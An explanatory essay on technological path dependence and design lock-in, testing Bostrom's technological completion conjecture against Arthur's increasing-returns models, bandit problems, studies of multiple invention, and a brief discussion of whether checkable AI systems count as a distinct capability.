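# Path Dependence and Design Lock-in: Can a Dominant Technology Keep Others from Ever Being Built?

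## The completion conjecture and what lock-in means

Most technologies begin as several rival designs and settle on one. Early cars ran on steam, electricity or petrol before the petrol engine took over, and nearly everyone who types in English uses the QWERTY keyboard. Historians and economists call an outcome like this path dependent when it depends partly on the order in which things happened, and locked in when the people involved can no longer leave it without a push from outside. A winning design can clearly make its rivals scarce, but it is much less clear that it can stop anyone from ever getting a rival to work, and so permanently deprive people of something only that rival would have let them do.

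In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which, if true, rules this out for any technology that matters.

### The conjecture and its qualifiers

Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will at some point obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", where "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He offers this as a bolder form of the expectation that most such capabilities will arrive in the long run while development continues on a broad front. He accepts that someone may find the general idea plausible without thinking the conjecture strictly true. They may then look for exceptions, and lock-in is a candidate.

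The meaning of the completion conjecture depends heavily on the word "capabilities". Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, for useful information that people can pass on to one another, so language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping all count. A farmer's tractor is strictly an artifact, and the technology is the information people need to make tractors. A capability is what such information enables people to do, and Bostrom says explicitly that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

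Bostrom does not define "important" or "basic", and the words are easy to leave out. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* at first included both, but later versions have "all possible technological capabilities" instead. That claim is much easier to refute, as Anders Sandberg shows in *Differential Technology Development*. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten kinds of part in a hundred positions already give 10^100 arrangements, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Resources and time are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, calls this "an uninteresting complaint". He asks instead whether an advanced civilisation can achieve all the significant capabilities, or could achieve a missing one if somebody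 needed or wanted it.

The conjecture applies only while research continues, so it would not be disproved if humanity died out or a very stable regime ended all inquiry. A local ban or a slow decade would not stop research in this sense. Neither would a dominant design, since firms and laboratories keep working, often harder than before, to improve the winner. Lock-in can therefore test the conjecture.

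Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could fail. First, a capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that no amount of effort would achieve it. He argues that needing many steps would not make a capability unreachable, because people can work through a sequence of feasible steps given enough time. The obstacle would have to be something like an enormously complex, error-intolerant system that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. Second, an important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues.

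Lock-in can keep a workable technology from ever being developed, because an early leader draws the money and skills that the alternative needs. Under Bostrom's wording, this would refute the completion conjecture only if the neglected technology were the only way to reach some capability and stayed neglected for as long as research continued. Bostrom expects general progress to eventually make neglected routes cheap to develop.

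Sandberg's phrasing is even harder to refute. Suppose any competent team could develop a technology in ten years, but nobody ever does. This would be a counterexample to Bostrom's version if the capability is important and has no other source, but not to Sandberg's, because the ability is still available to anyone who wants it. Lock-in would count against Sandberg's version only if it removed that ability.

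### Capabilities and designs

Suppose that a keyboard layout better than QWERTY exists, which is disputed, and that almost nobody uses it. The capability here is typing text into a machine with ten fingers, and QWERTY is one design that provides it. People who type already have the capability, so ignoring the other layout doesn't reduce what humanity can do. The other layout has also been invented, and anyone can switch a computer to it. At worst, people type more slowly than they could. An unused layout alone therefore doesn't refute the completion conjecture.

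Sandberg has a similar example from inside the computer, where relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve as switching components. The example also shows that the distinction between designs and capabilities is not always sharp, since nobody could make a pocket telephone out of relays. A large enough difference in size, cost or speed lets people do things they could not do before, and a choice between designs then becomes a difference in capability.

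Economists of innovation have faced a version of this problem. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, review decades of work that separates a product's "service characteristics", roughly how it performs for its users, from its "technical characteristics", its inner workings. They point out that whether two designs count as the same depends on the level of detail. That level can be fine enough that no two artifacts are the same, or coarse enough that they all are. At one level, the internal combustion engine beat steam and electricity for the motor car in 1902. At a finer level, the V-8 beat other combustion engines in the 1930s.

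The same goes for capabilities. If "typing on this particular layout" counts as one, every abandoned layout refutes the conjecture, and if only capabilities as broad as "communicating" count, nothing could refute it. The words "important" and "basic" have to set a level of detail between these two, but Bostrom doesn't specify which.

That freedom is easy to abuse. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* criticises a stronger claim from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and holds that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. Drago, who co-founded a rival AI start-up, calls this unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology never built was not decisively important, or that it will arrive "eventually". Bostrom's conjecture is much weaker, since he accepts that history may have forks that lead to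 quite different technological systems, and that funding can bring one capability forward ahead of another. Drago's objection still applies to it if its defenders decide which capabilities were important only after seeing which were developed. A fair test has to name the capability before looking at the record.

### Dominance, path dependence and lock-in

William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT developed the idea of a dominant design in 1978 from a study of the car industry. A dominant design is the one that most producers and users of a technology have settled on. In their account, firms first try many versions of a new product because nobody knows what it can do or what its users will want. Then one version combines features that earlier products had introduced separately, and it appeals to a broad class of buyers. Competitors copy it or leave the market. After that, firms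 put most of their effort into making the standard product cheaply and less into inventing new kinds of product.

Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* explains why alternatives then stall. In a mature industry, the equipment and the product fit each other so closely that even a small change requires others. Change is costly and the likely gain is often marginal, so most innovation is incremental.

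Lock-in need not be permanent. The standard example, reprinted from Abernathy and Utterback in MIT Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), is the Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936. For about fifteen years manufacturers stretched and refined that concept, and airlines' operating cost per passenger-mile fell by a further half before jets arrived. Scholars disagree about how typical this is. Murmann and Frenken report that Utterback and Fernando Suarez studied seven product classes and found that in each a dominant design emerged once and lasted as long as the product had customers, whereas Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman saw a cycle in which each dominant design held until a new technology displaced it.

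Dominance does not prove that history mattered, either. The winner may have been the best compromise among the things users wanted, in which case it would probably win again if the contest were rerun. Or it may have gained a small early lead, perhaps by luck, that became unbeatable because larger volumes made it cheaper. Only the second case is path dependence, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes "rather than simply on current conditions". Choices can outlast the passing reasons people had for making them. The argument for permanent exclusion relies on a stricter, mathematical definition.

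Lock-in is a state that a path-dependent process cannot leave without an outside push. This state can be harmless. A country that drives on the right is locked in, but its drivers lose nothing by it. The economist Paul David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, in which a market leaves people worse off than they could be. He adds that path-dependent models differ in whether and how they lock in. So a dominant technology need not be path-dependent, and a path-dependent one need not be locked in.

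Sandberg also calls the conjecture "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology", but the denial is narrow. He grants that path dependence shapes the stock of technology for a time, and that early technologies hold back later ones by attracting investment, setting standards and shaping regulations. Most studies of path dependence, he argues, cover short stretches of history, while the conjecture concerns the whole span. The conjecture can hold even if the timing, order and choice of design all depend on accident, and fails only if accident determines which important capabilities people ever get. *Are Technologies Inevitable* draws a similar distinction. It describes strong path dependence in the timing, sequence and details of technologies, and offers only as a suspicion that the major paradigms tend to show up eventually.

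### Delayed, displaced, never developed

Writers on lock-in often run together losses of very different size. Three grades are enough to separate them.

A design is delayed if it comes late. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so the technology of the time was not the only obstacle. A design is displaced if somebody built it but few people use it, as happened to steam and electric cars after petrol cars became dominant. A design is never developed if nobody ever gets it to work.

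Only the last of these can count against the conjecture, and only if the design was the sole route to something important. Even if the conjecture is true, delay can harm people who need a technology before it arrives. Sandberg observes that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

"Never developed" is also the hardest grade to establish, because we can observe only that a thing does not exist yet, and the reason may be unclear. Sandberg mentions military weather modification, which the United States tried during the Vietnam War and which a 1977 convention restricted. Nobody has made it militarily useful since. The treaty may have stopped the work, or the technique may never have worked well, since cloud seeding was unreliable before any treaty existed. To argue for lock-in, one has to rule out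 such explanations, as well as the possibility that hardly anybody wanted the technology.

### Is checkable AI a capability?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about the future of AI are fundamentally about how technological change works, more than about the machines. One such dispute concerns lock-in. Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a training process adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. People cannot tell by reading those numbers why the system gives the answers it does. Some researchers would rather build systems whose reasoning people can follow or whose properties they can prove mathematically. If deep learning absorbs the field's money, hardware and talent, such systems may never perform as well. Whether that would be an exception to the conjecture depends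 on whether "a highly capable AI system whose workings can be checked" describes a capability or only a design.

One can describe lock-in to deep learning as similar to lock-in to a keyboard layout. On this view, deep learning provides capabilities such as translating a contract or diagnosing an illness, and a transparent system would be another way of doing the same things. If nobody ever built one, humanity would lose a design but not a capability.

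This seems too quick. Two typists with different layouts produce the same page, and a reader doesn't need to know which layout each used. Two AI systems may produce the same diagnosis, but if people can check only one of them, they can find out before relying on that one whether it will go wrong in a case they have not tried. This is a capability in the ordinary sense of the word, and an important one for anyone deciding whether to put such a system in charge of a power grid.

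It is harder to say whether this capability is basic, because "highly capable and checkable" combines two properties. People could have powerful AI from deep learning, and checkable systems for small, well-defined tasks, but never have both in one machine. Bostrom's text does not settle whether a combination counts as basic when each half has already been achieved. A defender of the conjecture could say that it does not, but would then have to admit that the conjecture implies rather little for anyone who wants the two together.

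The word "only" matters here too, because researchers are also trying to explain deep-learning systems after training. If they succeed well enough for people to check those systems, the capability will exist without the transparent designs. Neglecting those designs would therefore leave a capability on Bostrom's list unobtained only if deep learning cannot be made checkable after training and nobody ever makes the alternatives capable enough.

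## The case that every important capability arrives eventually

Bostrom gives two reasons to think that neglect never closes off a capability for good. People may get the same capability through some other technology. Or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort is enough.

In most apparent counterexamples, a society loses one design but can still get the same capability another way. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, can still heat its homes with gas or hydroelectricity. To block a capability permanently, lock-in would also have to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

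Somebody eventually builds the neglected technology itself, rather than a substitute, because the cost of developing it falls even while nobody works on it. Any development project draws on materials, instruments and theory, which people working on other problems keep improving. For example, Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time almost certainly ruled out a working one, as Brian Potter explains in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Bell Labs built its transistor two decades later, and learned of Lilienfeld's patent only when it applied for its own in 1948.

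Bostrom compares the space of basic capabilities to a large box of finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. How people pour the sand decides where the heaps rise and how fast, but "if you keep pouring, eventually the whole space gets filled". The analogy is persuasive because once a heap of sand is steep enough, further grains run down its sides into the empty corners. The easier-route argument is that knowledge does the same. Someone who believes in permanent lock-in would put partitions in the box, and someone impressed by how many machines are possible would let the box grow as the sand falls. The analogy assumes a box of fixed size with no partitions, so it explains the conjecture well but gives no evidence for it.

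Bostrom concedes that history may have real branching points, and even that a rerun might contain no Industrial Revolution. But an outcome can be predictable when the path to it is not. In the same paper, he notes that nobody may be able to say where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, though everyone knows where she will be after five. This reasoning applies to technology only if development continues on every branch and eventually reaches the same capabilities.

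### What "eventually" requires

The word "eventually" can be made precise. Let p_t be the probability that somebody develops a given technology in year t, if nobody has done so before. The probability that it is still undeveloped after T years is the product

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_T).

When p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the product is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the p_t. If the sum grows without limit, the probability that the technology never arrives is zero. If the sum converges to a finite value and success isn't certain in any year, there is still some chance that it never arrives.

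Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the chance of developing a technology is a constant 0.1% a year. The probability that it is still undeveloped is then 37% after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000. Now suppose the chance starts at 1% a year but shrinks by a tenth every year as interest fades. The yearly chances then add up to only 0.1, and the probability that the technology is never developed is about 90%, even though research never stops and the yearly chance never reaches zero.

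If the chance declines more slowly, from 1% in the first year to half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of these chances grows without limit and the technology is certain to arrive eventually. But there is about an 87% chance that it would still be missing after a million years, so the conjecture could be true of this technology without being reassuring.

Bostrom himself states essentially this condition when discussing a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering. He says the cycle must eventually break unless the chance of breaking it falls to zero quickly enough. The same condition should apply to the completion conjecture.

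In these terms, the cheap-route argument is that p_t holds steady or rises because the task keeps getting easier. The indirect-route argument is that the relevant p_t is the chance that somebody reaches the capability by any route, which is at least as large as the chance for the most promising single route. For that chance to dwindle to nothing, interest would have to die away on every route at once. Any positive floor under p_t, however low, is enough to defend the case for eventual arrival, and a few stubborn enthusiasts in a large population might supply one.

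The argument's weak point is that p_t depends on both how hard the task is and how many people attempt it. If nobody attempts it, it won't be achieved, however easy it would have been. But interest can return. The technology writer Kevin Kelly recounts in the "Convergence" chapter of *What Technology Wants* that biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1865 theory of heredity for 35 years. Three of them then arrived at it independently within a few years of one another, because they now had problems that it solved.

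### Independent invention

Nobody can measure p_t for a technology that does not exist. The nearest substitute is how often a second inventor was close behind the first, since the second would probably have made the invention if the first had died young.

In 1922 the Columbia sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The electric railway had at least six claimants, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Kelly builds much of his case for inevitability on lists like theirs. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several such lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small, independent chance of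 success. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are nearly interchangeable.

But a Poisson pattern implies gaps as well as duplicates. If each possible discovery had one discoverer on average over some period, then under this pattern 18% would have two discoverers and 8% three or more, but 37% would have none. No list of multiple discoveries can include the missed ones. People who come later may still make them, so the question is again whether the chance of discovery falls over time.

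Kelly's most striking case comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept rival nuclear programmes apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each derived the four-factor formula, which scientists use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Their versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of them went on to produce the bomb. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable but its particular expression was not. That seems right, but the teams had all learned the same published physics before the war. Their agreement shows that separate teams can reach the same next step from shared knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that a technology will arrive when it is many steps away and nobody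 is working towards it.

Counts of historic inventions also support this case. Potter looked for plausibly independent efforts at about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. He found at least some parallel effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the patent scholar Mark Lemley goes further, writing that two or more teams arrived at almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the genuine exceptions were often accidents.

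The gap between Potter's two figures matters because a technology counts as developed only when somebody gets it to work. Danny Hillis, an inventor whom Kelly interviewed, guesses that for every ten people who imagine a possibility, one sees how it might be done, and that a similar fraction drops out at each later stage. His numbers are a rule of thumb, but if they are even roughly right, good evidence that many people will have an idea is much weaker evidence that many will make it work.

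Studies that try to cover all ideas, famous or not, find far less duplication. The economist Matt Clancy reviews them in *How common is independent discovery?*. One is the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of academic scientists, which Kelly also uses. Just over 60% of respondents said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and Kelly treats such impressions as his strongest evidence. Clancy looks instead at the 1.2% who said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared databank before publication. More than one independent team worked on about 2.9% of the proteins.

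Clancy then considers what happens if a scientist abandons an idea. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the probability that nobody does within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. He notes that this assumes the rate is constant, when it might rise as knowledge fills in around the idea or fall as the field moves on. The assumption matters a great deal over longer periods. At a steady 2% a year, the probability that the idea would still be unpublished after two centuries is less than 2%.

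There is good reason to think rates like these are too low. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries made only once would have been made again independently if the news had not got out, because people who hear that a rival has succeeded usually stop. Their unfinished work is then not counted as a second discovery. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard describing how he dropped a set of questions once other authors had taken them up.

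Over time the backups may also have become scarcer. Kelly reports from Simonton's list that duplicated discoveries have become more frequent over the centuries. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, find the opposite in American patents. They traced interferences, cases in which the Patent Office found that independent applicants were claiming the same invention. These involved 2.71% of issued patents in 1864–1901, 1.43% in 1950–1962 and 0.05% in 1998–2014. Patent procedure and the drafting of claims changed a good deal over that period, and the true fall could be larger or smaller. But the language of the patents themselves, in over 11 million documents, also grew less alike. (That result depends on the method of comparison, and an older method shows the reverse.)

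Their explanation is that reaching the frontier has become more expensive, so inventors choose positions further from their competitors to make the investment worthwhile. In Bostrom's sand analogy, the sand now covers more of the floor but more thinly, so fewer people are ready to replace any one inventor. However, most patents are minor, and Potter saw no clear change in how often multiple invention occurred among his historic cases.

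### Separate civilisations

Isolated societies allow a test over a longer period, since they could not copy from each other. Kelly draws on the archaeologist John Troeng, who catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia). People in the Americas also made 22 of them. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical sequence.

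These figures are high, even allowing for the loose dating of prehistory. Some of the order is necessary, since thread must come before woven cloth, but Kelly also notes regularities with no obvious cause, such as pottery always preceding metalwork. The main problem with this evidence for the conjecture is that Troeng's 53 innovations are all ones that the three regions shared. They can show that shared technologies arrived in a similar order, but not how many technologies one region developed and another never did.

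*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by three founders of the automation company Mechanize, argues that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem, and that future technologies will arrive in a roughly fixed order and manner. It bases this on cases of simultaneous invention and on a comparison between the Spaniards who landed in Mexico in 1519 and the Aztecs, whose civilisation had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated agriculture, street grids, currency, cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and the concept of zero.

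The comparison supports less than that. Europeans got zero from India through the Islamic world rather than inventing it themselves, and the Spaniards had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. A defender of the completion conjecture may well be right that these technologies were only delayed, since the conquest ended the Aztecs' independent development. But the delays are hard to reconcile with the claim that roughly the same technologies arrive in roughly the same way.

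Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because other fuels work about as well, so the proper test is a technology that gives people something unique, such as nuclear weapons. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and that any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. This partly answers Drago's complaint that their thesis is unfalsifiable, because they specify in advance that people will be unable to forgo technologies with quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. But it also narrows the thesis to exclude capabilities whose benefits are slow or spread thinly over everyone, and Bostrom's "important" capabilities surely include some of those. The essay ends with a recruitment notice for the company, whose business depends on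 the conclusion.

### Clancy's middle view

In *Are Technologies Inevitable*, Clancy takes a position between Kelly's and that of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that a tiny change early in evolution would have sent everything down another channel. Clancy thinks the details of technologies are path-dependent but major paradigms probably turn up anyway.

The evidence for strong path dependence includes two episodes in which politics split the scientific world. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar every year until the war ended, and they did not fully converge afterward.

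George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how, during the Cold War, Andrei Kolmogorov's school in Moscow opened up areas of mathematics that Americans hardly touched. When contact resumed, American citations of Soviet work rose sharply. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague on a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years, even after asking everyone in America who might know. So a large and well-funded research community can miss a discoverable result for decades. We can't tell whether the Americans would eventually have found these results themselves, because they learned them from the Soviets first.

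Clancy's other reason is the number of possible combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models of growth in which people make new technologies by combining old ones, so the possibilities multiply ever faster. In Martin Weitzman's version, investigating each possibility also takes research effort. Early on, a society can try everything, but as the combinations accumulate, its research effort limits how many it can try. If the possibilities grow faster than that effort, people will never investigate most of them.

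But most possible technologies may not matter. Clancy suggests that only a small share of them could be useful, that many lines of inquiry can lead to the same regularities of nature, and that human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead and skip what is plainly useless.

Important ideas also attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how much attention each protein's structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, and found many more teams working on the promising ones. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved independently received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. The extra people working on important ideas probably explain much of the difference between Potter's historic inventions and the 2–3% that Clancy finds for ordinary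 research. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, a figure Clancy uses only as an example, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years drops to 12%.

That protection depends on people recognising an idea's importance in advance. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to matter but did not look promising, because so few people work on them that a single resignation can leave nobody. Neglected designs could easily be among them if a rival's success makes them look pointless. Potter is less worried, because the overall rate of multiple invention is high even though his list includes inventions whose value people saw only later, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate a separate rate for those inventions. His list also could not have included an important idea that nobody ever pursued.

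## The case that an early lead can shut out rivals for good

A rival design's success can turn people away from a design they would otherwise have chosen. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that if a firm's costs fall as it grows, one firm should end up with the whole market, but he could not say which. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) went further by modeling buyers who choose one at a time, in an order set by chance.

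Before Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the prevailing view among economists was that markets choose the best technology, according to the social scientist Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Arthur showed that whether they do depends on how a technology's value changes as more people use it. In *Increasing Returns*, he recalls that four leading journals turned the paper down over six years before it was published.

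### Two designs and a queue of buyers

Two new designs, A and B, do the same job, and both are better than the old machine that everyone owns. People's old machines wear out one at a time, and each person must then choose A or B immediately. Later improvements do not reach machines already bought. Half the buyers, whom Arthur calls R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Each buyer knows what both designs offer at that point and takes the one that offers them more.

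What a design offers rises with the number of people who have already bought it, because use brings experience and makers build that experience into better versions. Puffert illustrates this with the following numbers, which he adapted from Arthur's 1989 paper:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of B |
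| S-agent | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of B |

At first everyone buys the technology they prefer. A's lead over B goes up by one whenever an R-agent arrives and down by one whenever an S-agent does. To an onlooker who does not know the order in which the agents will arrive, each change looks like a coin toss.

S-agents prefer B by 2 points, and each buyer in A's lead offsets 0.1 of that, so a lead of 20 leaves them indifferent. At a lead of 21, an S-agent gets 0.1 more from A and buys it. R-agents already buy A, so every later purchase lengthens the lead. Arthur calls this point an absorbing barrier because a random walk that reaches it cannot leave. There is another barrier where B leads by 21.

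Suppose S-agents stick with their favourite at a lead of exactly 20, where they are indifferent. The problem is then the gambler's ruin of probability textbooks, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* points out. Two players with 21 coins each bet one coin per toss until one of them has everything. From a tie, each design takes the market half the time, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 buyers. If A is already 7 ahead, which can easily happen by luck, it needs to gain 14 more while B needs to gain 28, so A wins with probability 28/42, or two thirds.

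Such markets vary widely around the average. About half settle within 335 buyers, while about one in 200 has still not settled after 2,000.

Arthur uses the random order in which adopters arrive to represent everything an observer cannot see, such as whose machine happened to break first. Someone with complete knowledge could predict the result. Arthur adds that few real markets match the model exactly. More often, people adopt a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and by then too much else depends on it for them to switch easily.

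In this table neither design is better overall. If the S-agents' starting payoff for choosing B were 12, B would be better, because the average starting payoff would be 10 if everyone used B, against 9 if everyone used A. A would then need a lead of 41 to win over the S-agents, while B would still need only 21 to win over the R-agents. B's higher quality improves its odds, but a run of early luck would still give A the whole market with probability 21/62, or about 34%.

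### When early accidents wash out

Some technologies get worse as more people adopt them. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power in Norway, where engineers use the good sites first and each further dam costs more. Suppose each earlier buyer of a design lowers its payoff by 0.1 instead of raising it by 0.1. Once A leads by more than 20, even R-agents prefer B, so A's lead shrinks. Neither design can ever lead by more than 21. After 10,000 purchases, A's share must be between 49.9% and 50.1%, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

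If payoffs do not change with adoption, buyers always choose their favourite. The lead can grow without limit, but much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 purchases a typical lead is about 100, which puts A's share within about half a percentage point of 50%.

Increasing returns don't guarantee lock-in either. Arthur notes that both designs can survive if the gains from experience run out. If each design in the first table stopped improving after 15 buyers, experience could add at most 1.5 points. That is less than the 2-point gap between a person's favourite and the alternative, so nobody would ever switch. Lock-in therefore requires the advantage of being popular to grow larger than the differences between users' preferences. Arthur mentions cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider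 range of cotton.

Paul David's definitions of path dependence cover all of these cases. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) uses the term "ergodic" from probability theory. An ergodic process can get from any state to any other, directly or through intermediate steps, so its past stops influencing it in the long run. Arthur's market with diminishing returns behaves like this. David first defines path dependence negatively, as what happens when a process is not ergodic and cannot shake free of its history. He then defines a path-dependent process positively, as one whose long-run distribution of outcomes evolves as a consequence of its own history.

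Path dependence in David's strict sense requires a process with at least two states it cannot leave, such as "everyone buys A" and "everyone buys B". Lock-in, in his terms, is entry into the "trapping region" around one of them. If a process has only one such state and can reach it from every other state, it will end there whatever accidents happen along the way, so it is not path dependent in this sense. David calls such a system "pre-destined", though not deterministic. The completion conjecture describes the history of technology in much the same way.

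In early papers that Puffert summarises, David listed three conditions that produce such traps. The first is technical interrelatedness, which means the parts of a system have to fit one another. A household's plugs must fit its sockets, and the two rarely wear out together, so people keep replacing each with the kind that fits the other. The second is increasing returns to scale in using a common technique, as when appliance makers can sell one model to everybody. The third is investment in equipment or training that people cannot easily undo, which makes switching expensive. The first two make gradual change impractical, because anyone who switches alone loses compatibility with everyone else, while rapid change requires many people to coordinate.

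### A better design that nobody starts

Chance plays no role in Arthur's second example. All the buyers are alike, and the designs differ in how fast they improve. The payoff to a buyer is 10 + 0.1n for design A and 4 + 0.3n for design B, where n is the number of people who have already bought that design.

| Earlier buyers of the same design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
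| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

Suppose technology A gives its first buyer 10 points and each later buyer 0.1 more than the last, while B starts at 4 points and gains 0.3 with each purchase. The first buyer chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, because nobody has bought B and it has not improved. By the hundredth buyer, the comparison is 19.9 against 4. Each buyer chooses the option that gives them more points, but the first hundred would have received 1,885 points in total if they had all bought B, instead of 1,495 from A. B gives the larger total for any group of more than 61 buyers.

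The early buyers of B would bear the cost. The first would lose 6 points compared with buying A, and the benefit would go to people far back in the queue. (If someone owned B and foresaw all this, they could sell it cheaply at first and recover the loss later, which is one of the main objections to Arthur's account.)

The table can also be used to calculate how large a subsidy B would need. To get B going at the very start, a government would have to make up the difference for the first 20 buyers, for a total of 63 points. If it waited until 100 people had bought A, it would have to compensate 54 buyers, for a total of about 435 points. Arthur therefore advises governments that have a clear favourite to act early, since a small subsidy does nothing once a market has locked in. He also admits that it may be hard to know which design deserves the subsidy, and that exploring many unknown paths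 is costly.

In the first table, luck decides the winner, but neither design is better. In the second, the worse design wins, but the payoffs alone determine that outcome, so anyone who knew them could have predicted it. The popular idea that an accident can lock the world into the worse technology requires that luck decide the winner and that the worse design win, as in the variant of the first table where B was better but still lost a third of the time.

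### Why a careful chooser may stop testing

Buyers in Arthur's model ignore how their purchases affect later buyers. A single planner who chose for everyone, thought ahead and knew the figures in the second table would begin with B. But people usually learn how good a design is only by using it, so choosing one design means passing up a chance to learn about the other.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and each pull earns money and gives information about that machine alone. She has to balance trying machines that might be better against playing the one that looks best. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild applied this problem to a shop setting its prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe his question as whether a seller who follows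 the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. Rothschild showed that the answer is generally no for a seller choosing among a fixed set of prices.

An invented example shows why. Someone must use either design A or design B each year, and gets one point whenever the design works. She knows that A works in half of all years. She thinks B is equally likely to be good, working in 70% of years, or bad, working in 30%. She values a point next year at 90% of a point this year.

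She should start with B, because she gives up nothing on average and learns something. Each success multiplies the odds that B is good by 7/3, and each failure divides them by the same amount. To get the highest expected total, she should stay with B until its failures outnumber its successes by two, when the probability that B is good has fallen to 16%, and then move to A. After that she gets no more evidence about B, so she never has a reason to go back. If B is good, there is a (3/7)², or 18%, chance that it falls two behind at some stage and she permanently abandons the better design, even though she has chosen rationally throughout.

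The chance that she wrongly abandons B depends heavily on how much she values the future. If a point next year is worth 99% of a point now, she should persist until B is four behind, and that chance falls to about 3%. It approaches zero as she stops discounting the future. Harrison and colleagues likewise call discounting crucial to Andrew McLennan's extension of Rothschild's result. Most firms and governments discount the future, but the completion conjecture sets no deadline, so this kind of mistake counts against it only if nobody more patient ever takes up the question.

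Robin Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) models a central authority choosing between technologies of unknown merit under increasing returns, meaning that each improves with use. In this model, central control does better on average than a free market, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it is not necessarily the best. Testing one technology also distorts the comparison, because it improves that technology while the other stays as it was.

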